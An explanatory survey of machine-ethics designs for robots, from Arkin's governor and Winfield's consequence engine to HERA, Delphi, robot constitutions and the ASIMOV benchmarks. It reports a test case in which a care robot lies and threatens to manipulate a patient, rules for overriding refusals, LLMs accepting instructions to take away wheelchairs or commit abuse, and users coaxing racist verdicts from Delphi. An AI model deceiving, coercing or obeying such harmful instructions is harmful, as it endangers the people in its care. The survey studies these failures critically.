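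Matthias also objects that commanders can override the governor when they consider military necessity high, so he considers it an adviser. And he denies that a machine which cannot question its commands is a moral agent, since a soldier can refuse an immoral order. The governor does refuse some orders, but only on grounds that somebody listed beforehand. That may be enough for a commander who just wants fewer unlawful attacks, unless the list omits something important, such as a cemetery missing from the map.

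Arkin and colleagues think their design could also suit robots in homes and hospitals. A veto is less useful there. In uncertain cases, the governor stops the drone from firing, which is usually the safe choice for nearby civilians, but a care robot that does nothing while a resident walks towards the top of the stairs leaves that resident at risk of a fall.

### Consequences as scores

Winfield's robot can act to prevent harm. He explained on Robohub that consequentialism is the easiest theory to build into a robot, because a machine can estimate consequences by simulation. His consequence engine simulates and scores the outcome of each possible action before the robot moves.

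*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the scoring using the example of a robot and a human who is walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
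| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the human reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and right, and accepts a collision that it would normally avoid.

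Winfield and colleagues ran the experiment with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and others played the humans. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, that only A could detect. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by A.

When alone, A always steered around the hole. When one robot "human" headed for the hole, A left its route, drove close enough to make the other robot swerve, and continued to its goal. It succeeded every time, though Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs they did.

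They then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, in 33 runs. A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%. Many of the failures happened because the "humans" started at equal distances from the hole and A had no rule for choosing between them, so it could turn towards one and then the other until it was too late to save either. Most of its successes were due to luck, because small differences in starting position or timing made one "human" appear to be in danger first.

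Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing, but thought the rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That makes sense for a choice between a child and an adult. But when the two are alike in every relevant way, tossing a coin would be fair to both and would probably have saved at least one of them in most runs. The 14 runs in which the robot saved neither are therefore weaker evidence about moral dilemmas than they seem, and mostly show that a robot that keeps recalculating also needs a way to stick to a decision.

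The experiment was also simpler than real use would be. A got its information from an external tracking system, not its own cameras. Its model of the world was fixed in advance, and its predictions were based on the others continuing to move in a straight line. Sharkey adds that the robot's behaviour has more to do with safety than morality, and that its programmers had already set the preferences it acted on. She thinks the robot and Arkin's governor may have more in common with Moor's cash machine than with his explicit ethical agents.

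### Proving that the robot will do it

A run of successes can't show that a robot will always choose correctly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the consequence engine in a form they could check by computer. They used model checking, which examines every course a program can take. Because this requires a limited number of situations, they replaced the arena with a simulated five-by-five grid.

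They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes it lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not get there in time. But they did prove that a human never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. Buyers of a safety device might reasonably want such a guarantee, provided they also know how often there is no safe path.

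The rebuilt engine also handled conflicts differently. The original robot added up weighted scores, so if the weights were badly chosen, a large gain for the robot could outweigh a danger to a human. The new version first kept only the actions that were best for humans, then used the robot's own safety to choose among them. It still judged actions by their consequences, but in a strict order of priority much like that of Asimov's laws.

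Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) adapted the idea to follow Asimov's laws more closely, using a Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to Nallur, their engine gave a large penalty to any predicted breach of the First Law and smaller ones to breaches of the Second and Third. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that the e-puck's engine evaluated every action available to it, while the Nao's evaluated only a sample. Sampling makes larger problems manageable, but the best action may not be in the sample. Nallur also worries that a typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield later showed how easily a programmer can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one.

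### Learning which duty comes first

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting others' choices, and that each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. He gave no fixed ranking, which is a problem for programmers because a robot most needs guidance when duties conflict. The Andersons applied their method of learning from judged cases to this problem.

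Their first medical program, MedEthEx, dealt with a patient who refuses treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each training case, the program received scores for how far each option satisfied or violated the relevant duties, together with the option that ethicists considered correct. It then searched for a general rule that fitted all the verdicts. According to Sharkey, it found that a worker should challenge a refusal if two conditions hold:

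- the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, and
- accepting it would either cause some harm or mean a severe loss of benefit.

Nallur describes a case in which a patient refuses an antibiotic that could cure an infection and save their life. The table below applies the learned rule to that case and two variations. The scores, which are illustrative and not the Andersons' own, range from 0 (accepting the refusal violates no duty) to −2 (accepting it severely violates a duty).

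| Case | Fully autonomous? | Duty to avoid harm | Duty to do good | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who misunderstands the danger refuses an antibiotic | No | −2 | −2 | Try again |
| A patient who misunderstands its purpose refuses a vitamin tablet | No | 0 | −1 | Accept |
| A patient with settled religious convictions refuses an antibiotic | Yes | −2 | −2 | Accept |

The antibiotic has the same scores in both cases, but the program gives different advice because it treats only one refusal as fully autonomous. Most of the moral reasoning therefore lies in judging whether a refusal is autonomous, which somebody has to do before the rule can apply. In Nallur's account, the program overrides the refusal because the patient might not foresee the consequences. Someone who applied that reasoning broadly could challenge almost any refusal that seemed unwise, and the right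 to refuse would then protect only patients who already agreed with their doctors.

The method has an advantage over hand-written priorities because ethicists often find it easier to agree on a particular case than on a general ranking of duties. The program also produces a rule that they can read and criticise, and a one-sentence rule is much easier to inspect than a large model trained on thousands of people's judgements. But the rule can only be as good as the cases it was learned from, and a few cases about refused treatment give no guidance on, for example, whether a robot should tell a daughter that her mother has stopped eating.

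MedEthEx only gave advice, which the nurse could ignore, and the Andersons never tested it with users in a hospital. They later put a related system, EthEl, on a Nao robot to handle medicine reminders. They acknowledged that it was limited but thought they could extend it.

### Why virtue is harder to specify

Virtue ethics requires good character and a balance between two vices, and it gives builders no list of forbidden actions or quantity to maximise. The medicine robot would neglect the resident if it gave too few reminders and nag her if it gave too many. The right number may change if she is grieving, or if she has been joking with the robot about its persistence all week. A programmer can set the number at three, but the robot would then be following a rule about reminders rather than exercising the virtue, which requires recognising when a different number would be better.

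Virtue also concerns motives. Two carers may give the same reminder, one out of kindness and the other to avoid a complaint, and only the first is acting well by Aristotle's standard. A robot has no motive in this sense, or at least none that anybody knows how to program. Virtue is also harder to test than a constraint, because character shows over months of varied behaviour, whereas a constraint can visibly fail in a single case.

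Few researchers have tried to write virtue ethics as a formal model. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, includes a model by the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia that covers Aristotelian ethics. Ganascia used a type of logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. A program can then hold that lying is wrong but withdraw that conclusion when a murderer asks where a friend is hiding. This captures Aristotle's view that general rules have exceptions that depend on the circumstances. It doesn't capture how a person learns to recognize an exception, since the programmer has to describe the murderer to the machine.

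Ramanayake and Nallur took a more practical approach with the medicine robot they simulated in 2024, treating its adjustable weights as something like its character. The result is useful, but it is virtue ethics only in a loose sense, because a consequentialist could use the same weights to represent how much each value matters.

### A robot that can switch theories

Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel (2017) present a software library that includes several ethical theories rather than one in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". They give three reasons for including several theories. An action that passes all of them is likely to be acceptable to more people. When the theories disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral personalities.

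HERA keeps its description of a situation separate from the principle that judges it. An engineer first describes the situation in a causal model, which contains:

- the actions open to the robot
- their possible consequences
- equations for what causes what
- a number for how good or bad each action or consequence is
- what the robot would intend by each action.

Each moral principle is a logical formula. The software checks whether an action satisfies the formula in the model. If it does, the principle permits the action. To switch theories, the engineer changes the formula and keeps the same model.

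The library treats one thing as the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. This matters for the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the principle sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to use the same harm as a means. A utilitarian formula does not include this distinction because it only compares totals.

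In one of HERA's test cases, Mr Smith refuses to exercise, so his care robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard unless he does, and he then exercises. Lindner and colleagues give the false belief a value of −1 and Mr Smith's health a value of +5. The utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids honesty. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means by which the robot gets him to exercise. Their Pareto principle rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It permits both lying and honesty, since each is better in one respect.

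The definition of cause can affect a verdict as much as the choice of theory. In another test case, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone on board unless the crew throw the biggest passenger into the sea. HERA's double effect principle permits this. The passenger would have drowned anyway, so by the library's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death. Many people would find that a strange reason, and a different definition might reverse the verdict.

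Lindner and colleagues also let the robot be uncertain about what people value. In their deliberately silly example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good, and it starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. After somebody praises a cake, the robot's confidence that it may bake one rises from 50% to 80% under the principle of double effect. Under the utilitarian principle, it stays at 50% because killing might still be better, and rises to 80% only after the robot sees people condemn a killing. The robot's ethical principle therefore affects what it can learn from people as well as what it does.

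They installed HERA on a physical robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas with people and explains its verdicts. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) later extended the library with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

### The house that would not evacuate

Engineers have to build every causal model by hand, and Dennis and Fisher describe how badly this can go wrong. They used Juno, a new version of HERA, to control a simulated smart home according to the double effect principle. If a fire broke out at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights so that people could see, and then tell them to leave. The engineers gave the residents' safety a value of +10 and gave the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity.

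The house did not evacuate its residents, because they needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence, and the doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, however small the harm and however great the benefit.

The software had applied the theory correctly, and each number looks reasonable individually. Dennis and Fisher conclude that even when the people affected have approved a system's values in advance, engineers should check separately that the software follows its theory and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as a fire at night. The house would have passed the first check but failed the second. The team that built Juno could not agree on the best solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a further result of the lights being on, so that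 the lights no longer count as a bad means.

### One runaway cart

In a simpler case, the model is correct and the theories still disagree. A runaway cart is heading towards two people. A robot can do nothing, divert the cart onto a side track where it will injure one person, or push a bystander into its path, which will injure the bystander and stop the cart. If each injury counts as −1, the three options total −2, −1 and −1.

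| Principle | Do nothing (−2) | Divert the cart (−1) | Push the bystander (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Double effect | Does not apply | Permits | Forbids |
| Cause no harm | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

The principle of maximising utility permits whatever action produces the best total. Diverting and pushing tie at −1, and it makes no difference how the injury comes about.

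**Double effect.** *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) sets out a version of this principle in which an action has to meet five conditions. It must not be bad in itself, the robot must intend something good, it must not intend anything bad, no bad consequence may be a means to the goal, and the good must outweigh the bad. Diverting the cart passes, because the injury on the side track does nothing to save the two people, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. If each person saved counts as +1 and the person injured as −1, the total is +1. Pushing gives the same total but fails, because the cart stops only by hitting the bystander. In HERA's published table of verdicts, inaction is marked "not applicable" because doing nothing has no direct consequences, but the accompanying text describes it as permissible.

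The principle of causing no harm forbids any harm that would not have happened if the robot had stayed still. It therefore rules out both rescues, so the robot may do nothing while two people get hurt.

No option satisfies all three principles. They conflict even when applied to the same facts and numbers, so better sensors or more careful predictions would not help. Whoever chooses the principle is making a moral choice, which the software cannot make for them, about whether the robot will injure one person to protect two and whether it may use somebody's body to do it.

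Taking a vote among the theories still requires someone to choose which theories to include, and that choice can change the result. Diverting the cart wins two votes out of three here. But Lindner and colleagues also formalise Asimov's First Law, which would forbid all three options, because each leaves somebody injured who would have been safe under another. If that principle is included, diverting gets two votes out of four and no longer has a majority.

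HERA's suggestion that a robot should ask a human works well when there is time. A care robot can easily check with a nurse before it lies to Mr Smith, but a robot cannot check with anyone while the cart is moving. If it waits for an answer, it does exactly what the ban on causing harm would require. So the designers of a robot that waits have also chosen a theory for emergencies, perhaps without noticing.

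### Recent systems, and what has run on a robot

Newer designs try to combine explicit reasons with the learning methods that most modern robots use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that designers who put ethics into the reward tend to produce consequentialism, because they assign numbers only to outcomes. The paper proposes a separate ethics module that learns a set of reasons and their order of priority. A reason creates an obligation by default, and when two obligations conflict, the one with higher priority prevails. This is close to Ross's view of duty and to what the Andersons were trying to learn from ethicists.

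Researchers have also used Arkin's idea of a governor outside the army. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies it to robots that handle objects, and aims to combine perception that adapts through learning with symbolic rules that people can inspect. This might help with the weakest part of Arkin's design, its reliance on accurate information about what the robot is facing. But if the learned part mistakes a hand for a tool, the governor will apply its rules correctly to the wrong object.

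*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that enforces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. These rules usually specify what a robot must do when something happens, and list the exceptions. A rule might require the medicine robot to log a refusal, or to call a nurse instead if the drug is critical. The system's designers tested a representative rule on ARI, a humanoid robot guiding a user through an exercise session, and the robot did what the rule required in the circumstances. They present this as a proof of concept, and the obligations were modest, such as greeting the user or displaying an exercise.

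In 2017 Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two projects, the Andersons' and their own, that had given physical robots even limited moral principles. There are more now, but much of the best-known work has run only as software.

| System | Source of its ethics | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor and adaptor | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Simulation |
| Consequence engine (2014) | Scores for predicted danger | Physical e-pucks, with a virtual hole |
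| Verified consequence engine (2015) | Danger scores, with humans first | Simulated grid |
| Asimov version of the engine | Penalties for breaking the Three Laws | Physical Nao |
| MedEthEx | Priorities learned from ethicists' verdicts | Advice software |
| EthEl | Weighing of duties about medicine | Physical Nao |
| Tunable medicine robot (2024) | Adjustable weights, inspired by virtue ethics | Simulation |
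| HERA | Several switchable principles | Software, and the physical robot IMMANUEL |
| Smart home in Juno | Double effect | Simulation |
| SLEEC enforcement (2026) | Rules with exceptions | Physical ARI |

A physical trial is better evidence than a simulation because motors slip, networks lag and robots never start in exactly the same place. In the 2014 experiment, these small variations determined which of the other robots A saved. But physical trials can still leave out the hardest part, which is interpreting the situation. The e-pucks relied on external tracking, and IMMANUEL reasons about situations that an engineer has already described. Before any of these theories could help with the refused dose, a care robot would have to work out for itself whether the resident had refused the pill, forgotten it or already taken it.

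## Training robots on human moral judgement

Engineers who write a moral theory into a robot first have to choose one, and in the runaway cart case that choice determines who gets hurt. Some researchers do without a theory and instead collect human judgements about particular situations, then train a model to predict what people would say about a new one. Others write rules in ordinary language and use a language model to work out what they require. Neither method requires anyone to define "harm" in code or build a causal model of every situation by hand.

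### The case for learning from judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give two reasons for starting from people's moral judgements. One is that machines are bad at applying abstract principles that conflict. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying to keep a rule against hurting people, and neither rule determines which takes priority. The other is that early AI researchers tried to write down the rules of intelligence and got programs that broke easily, whereas systems that learn from examples have done much better.

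The other reason to train robots on human judgements is that it leaves researchers less room to impose their own values. A programmer who codes a moral theory must decide which principles to consider. Drawing on many other people's views of familiar situations reduces that discretion, though Jiang and colleagues accept that some is unavoidable. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in various people's judgements about a range of cases. Rawls never tried it, because the technology of the time made it impractical.

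Training robots on human moral judgement is attractive because nobody has to choose a moral principle for them to follow. In surveys about a runaway cart, most people accept diverting it to save several others but reject pushing a bystander into its path. A model trained on their answers would probably reach the same verdicts as the principle of double effect.

Engineers who train a robot on human moral judgements still choose whom to ask, which situations to include and what to do when people disagree. Whom they ask matters because answers can differ systematically between countries, as the Moral Machine survey of driverless-car dilemmas found. As an example of disagreement, suppose 60% of people think a care robot should accept a patient's refusal of a dose and 40% think it should try persuasion. Always giving the majority's answer would settle the matter by vote, and whether moral questions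 should be settled that way is disputed.

People can also agree and be wrong. A model trained on common opinion in a slave-owning society would have approved of slavery, and would have scored well for accuracy when measured against that opinion. Rawls later argued that ethics has to use common judgements to correct some principles, and principles of justice to overrule some common judgements. Jiang and colleagues say that their own system works only from common judgements.

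### How Delphi learned

Delphi is the best-known attempt to train a model on everyday moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The system takes a short description of a situation and returns yes or no, or a brief verdict such as "it's rude".

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. About 1.5 million come from a single collection about everyday situations, and the rest from three smaller ones, including one on social prejudice. The workers were mostly educated white Americans.

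Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, an existing language model for answering common-sense questions, because they thought moral judgement often depends on common-sense knowledge. For instance, only someone who knows about live wires can see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

Delphi handled changes of context fairly well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added details of this sort. They reported that the details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and that the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases.

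The researchers also compared Delphi's answers with the workers' answers on examples that were not in its training data, and ran the same kind of test on general language models.

| Model | Agreement with the workers |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with no examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, with no examples | 79.5% |

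Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. Delphi was trained on a huge number of judgements from the same source as the test, while most of the other models had seen none. GPT-3 gained more than 22 percentage points from a few examples, so unfamiliarity with the sort of answer the test required may explain much of its poor performance without them. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data, which suggests that most of the judgements were easy.

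The figure of 92.8% measures agreement, and the workers might be mistaken. A model could score 100% by sharing every one of their errors.

### What the public and the critics found

People sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many users were trying to make it fail. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Users also easily got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and some in favour of genocide. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon made users tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

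In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers admit that Delphi also struggled with potentially unlawful acts. They give the example that being in a hurry never justifies running a red light. But an emergency might justify it, so a flat ban on illegal acts would produce different mistakes.

To measure prejudice in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. They counted any output that contradicted a statement as bias. They report that Delphi's outputs contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall, about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class, and none of those about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%, so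 some of the errors may be descriptions of an unequal world rather than endorsements of it. The test covers only explicit statements about rights, and a model could pass it while still producing harsher verdicts on the everyday conduct of some groups.

Delphi's answers also reflected the customs of the people whose judgements it was trained on. It correctly rated kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

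Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to Delphi's premise in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Delphi's makers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports what people think without telling them what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a model that produces moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. They also argued that a good description of public opinion would include the disagreements, whereas Delphi returns one verdict.

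Jiang and colleagues say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in their data. That disclaimer may be enough for a research website, but Talat's objection is much stronger against a robot. If a care robot predicts that most people would override a resident's refusal and then overrides it, the robot is treating the prediction as an instruction, and a disclaimer will not help the resident.

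### Putting principles back

Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes. For one, Delphi+, they collected new judgements on queries that the original Delphi had got wrong, many of them about race and other social groups. This cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other repair, Delphi Hybrid, adds explicit reasoning. Jiang and colleagues wanted it to deal with questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, which few people would get wrong. It works roughly like this:

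1. The program rewords the description and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, along with verdicts from hand-written rules, such as a rule against killing.
3. It links the verdicts that contradict or imply one another.
4. It searches for the set of verdicts that fits together best, discards the rest and takes its final answer from that set.

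People can inspect the result and see which verdicts the program rejected, which they cannot do with Delphi alone. But the hand-written rules come from ten principles in one philosopher's account of common morality, which somebody had to pick over its rivals. Adding the rules therefore brings back some of the choice between theories that learning from examples was supposed to avoid.

### When people prefer the machine's advice

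Newer language models give much longer moral answers than Delphi, and people often like these answers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. An earlier GPT model also justified moral judgements better than a representative sample of Americans did.

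These ratings show that the model can write advice that people find persuasive, but not that the advice was right. The raters had no independent standard of correctness, may have rewarded a clear and sympathetic style, and didn't have to follow the advice or live with the results. A columnist also writes to interest newspaper readers, and one columnist cannot represent everyone with expertise in ethics.

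The ratings matter even less for robots. Someone who writes to an advice column cares about the answer and has already picked out the relevant facts, but a care robot would have to notice for itself that a resident looks confused today, and then act. However, the ratings do suggest a danger that residents and staff may trust a robot's explanation because it is well phrased.

### How a robot constitution works

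A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that an AI model consults when it directs a robot. Google DeepMind used an early one in 2024 in AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a group of robots. Some of its rules were loosely based on Asimov's laws, and others ruled out tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. The ban on tasks involving people is sensible in an office, but it would make a robot little use as a carer.

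Suppose a resident tells a more capable robot to clear the table, and her pills are lying in a saucer.

1. The robot's camera takes a picture, and a model that can interpret images as well as text receives it together with the instruction.
2. The model proposes an action, such as emptying the saucer into the bin.
3. It compares the proposal with the constitution, which might contain a rule against throwing away medicine.
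4. If the action breaks a rule, the robot rejects it and tries something else or asks a person. Otherwise, the software that controls the arm carries it out.

The rule check does the same job as Arkin's ethical governor, but the governor needs somebody to first translate the world into simple logical statements. A language model can apply "do not throw away medicine" to a saucer of pills even if no programmer anticipated that case. But nobody can prove that the model will do so every time, the way Dennis and colleagues could for their simplified consequence engine.

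In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further by having AI models generate the constitutions from real-world data. They also had a model amend rules that were too crude. A rule against touching knives, for example, would stop a robot from emptying a dishwasher, so an amended version might allow it to hold a knife by the handle when nobody is within reach. The team compared constitutions of different lengths because a short general rule leaves nearly everything to the model's judgement, while a long list of specific rules can still miss an important case.

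### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, to test the rules. They started from real scenes and hospital injury reports, then used programs that generate text and images to produce many more safety problems of the same kind. A model scores well if its verdicts on what a robot should do match human preferences.

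With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched human preferences 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people. Sermanet and colleagues also showed a robot rejecting actions that its constitution prohibited. These results are useful evidence that written rules can improve a model's judgement. But about one verdict in six still went against human preferences, and a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day would run into many such cases. Some would be only a nuisance, such as wrongly refusing to move a cushion, but others could be more serious.

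The result about human-written rules is a little surprising. One possible explanation is that people who write rules from memory think of dramatic dangers, while hospital reports are full of dull ones such as wet floors and heavy boxes. The result also means that the people responsible for a robot may end up with rules they did not write and would need to read carefully before relying on them.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed this with ASIMOV-2.0, which they present in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests common-sense knowledge such as that a robot should not hand hot coffee to a child, and it has three parts:

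- written accounts of situations that could cause injury, based on American hospital records
- pictures in which a robot has to keep to physical limits
- videos in which a danger develops.

*ARC* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing robots once they are in use, summarises three weaknesses that the new tests revealed. The models understood danger better when it was described in text than when it was shown in video or when they had to act. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. The smaller models that can run on the robot itself did worse than large ones that run in a data centre. This third weakness is a problem for a home robot, because it loses access to the more careful model when its internet connection fails.

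Google DeepMind introduced another successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it tests a model that supervises the software controlling a robot's movements. The supervising model should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to what a robot has to do than judging a picture is. *ARC* calls such tests necessary but insufficient, because they don't certify a complete machine or establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For example, a model that passes could still be installed in a robot whose arm is too strong to be safe in a nursing home.

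### What models have agreed to do

Robots can pick up prejudice even if nobody asks them a moral question. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) explains how this might happen when a robot learns to move through a crowd by copying people. If people give some groups less room than others, the robot may do the same. Leaving gender or race out of the data is not enough to prevent this, because the robot can infer them from how people move. Groups that rarely appear in the data also tend to get worse results, since training rewards a model for doing well on common cases.

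Andrew Hundt and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in language models in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). Earlier work had found that one robot program was less likely to identify pictures of Black people as human. Hundt's team tested several highly rated language models, using existing methods for connecting such models to robots. They varied the description of the person involved in tasks such as deciding how close a robot should stand, what facial expression it should show, whom it should rescue and how it should help at home.

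The models treated people differently depending on these descriptions. For example, they labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. A robot that acted on such a label might watch a resident more closely than her neighbours just because she cannot speak.

In separate tests, Hundt and colleagues gave the models harmful instructions in ordinary language. The models accepted some that were dangerous, violent or illegal, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual abuse. Taking away a wheelchair needs no weapon or unusual skill. Staff might properly ask a robot to fold one up and put it in a cupboard, but the same movements would leave another resident stranded in bed. A filter that looks for violent words would not distinguish between the two requests.

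This study and the ASIMOV work are compatible, because a model can have a good average and still fail badly. Sermanet and colleagues measured an average over a huge number of situations, whereas Hundt and colleagues looked for particular failures that nobody should accept. Hundt and colleagues tested text output, so they did not show a physical robot carrying out the instructions, and the models they used are now more than two years old. Newer models may well refuse more of those instructions, but anyone who wants to put one into a robot should have to show that it does, and an average score is not enough to show that.

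### From judging a scene to acting in a real one

Refusing a bad order is also only part of safety. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many early tests checked whether a robot would abandon a task after a hazardous instruction. In a home, the instruction is usually harmless and the danger appears during the task. For example, a resident asks for soup, and while the robot is cooking, a towel slips towards the hot ring. Stopping would leave the towel where it is, so the robot has to move it or turn off the heat, and then finish the soup.

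Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no verdicts don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark, published in November, has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. The longer tasks matter because a reasonable step can lead to a dangerous one later. Researchers who have run models on physical robots also report large failures that questions about still pictures, and even simulations, often miss.

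Google's newest system has made some progress on acting. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. This is the company's account of its own product, in a situation where stopping is the right thing to do. Other results in the announcement show that following events is still hard for a model. When the model had to choose which of five levels of progress a task had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time. When it had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it succeeded in 91.3% of cases and was off by an average of almost a second, which is long enough to matter when the coffee is hot.

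The medicine robot needs the same abilities, since it must see whether the resident has taken her pill before it can judge what to do if she refuses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's permitted uses, tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as the first example.

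## Whether robots should be given moral reasoning at all

The technology ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about right and wrong in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies from eight researchers, who also disagree with one another. Two questions underlie the dispute: whether a robot that imitates moral judgement could be a real moral agent, and whether it needs to be one. For example, a robot might respond to a resident who refuses medication exactly as a good nurse would, without understanding any of what is happening, and a care home could still reasonably want that robot.

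### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi, whose view the EURON Roadmap recorded, had set it out in 2004 in a paper with Jeff Sanders that defended "mind-less morality". Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use its three criteria for an artificial agent:

- Interactivity: it takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them.
- Autonomy: it can act without a human directing it at the time.
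- Adaptability: it can adjust its behaviour to new situations.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent that can adapt as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whatever goes on inside it. A pill box that beeps at nine o'clock does not qualify because it never adapts, but a medicine robot that changes its reminders to suit the resident could. They still hold that only people can be responsible. If a machine causes evil, people can repair, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it deserves punishment.

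Critics think this account leaves out whatever makes agency moral, though they disagree about what that is. In *Moral Zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argued that only a being that has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. She thought that a program without feelings holds a value only as an entry on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance. HERA's score of −1 for Mr Smith's false belief fits this description fairly well.

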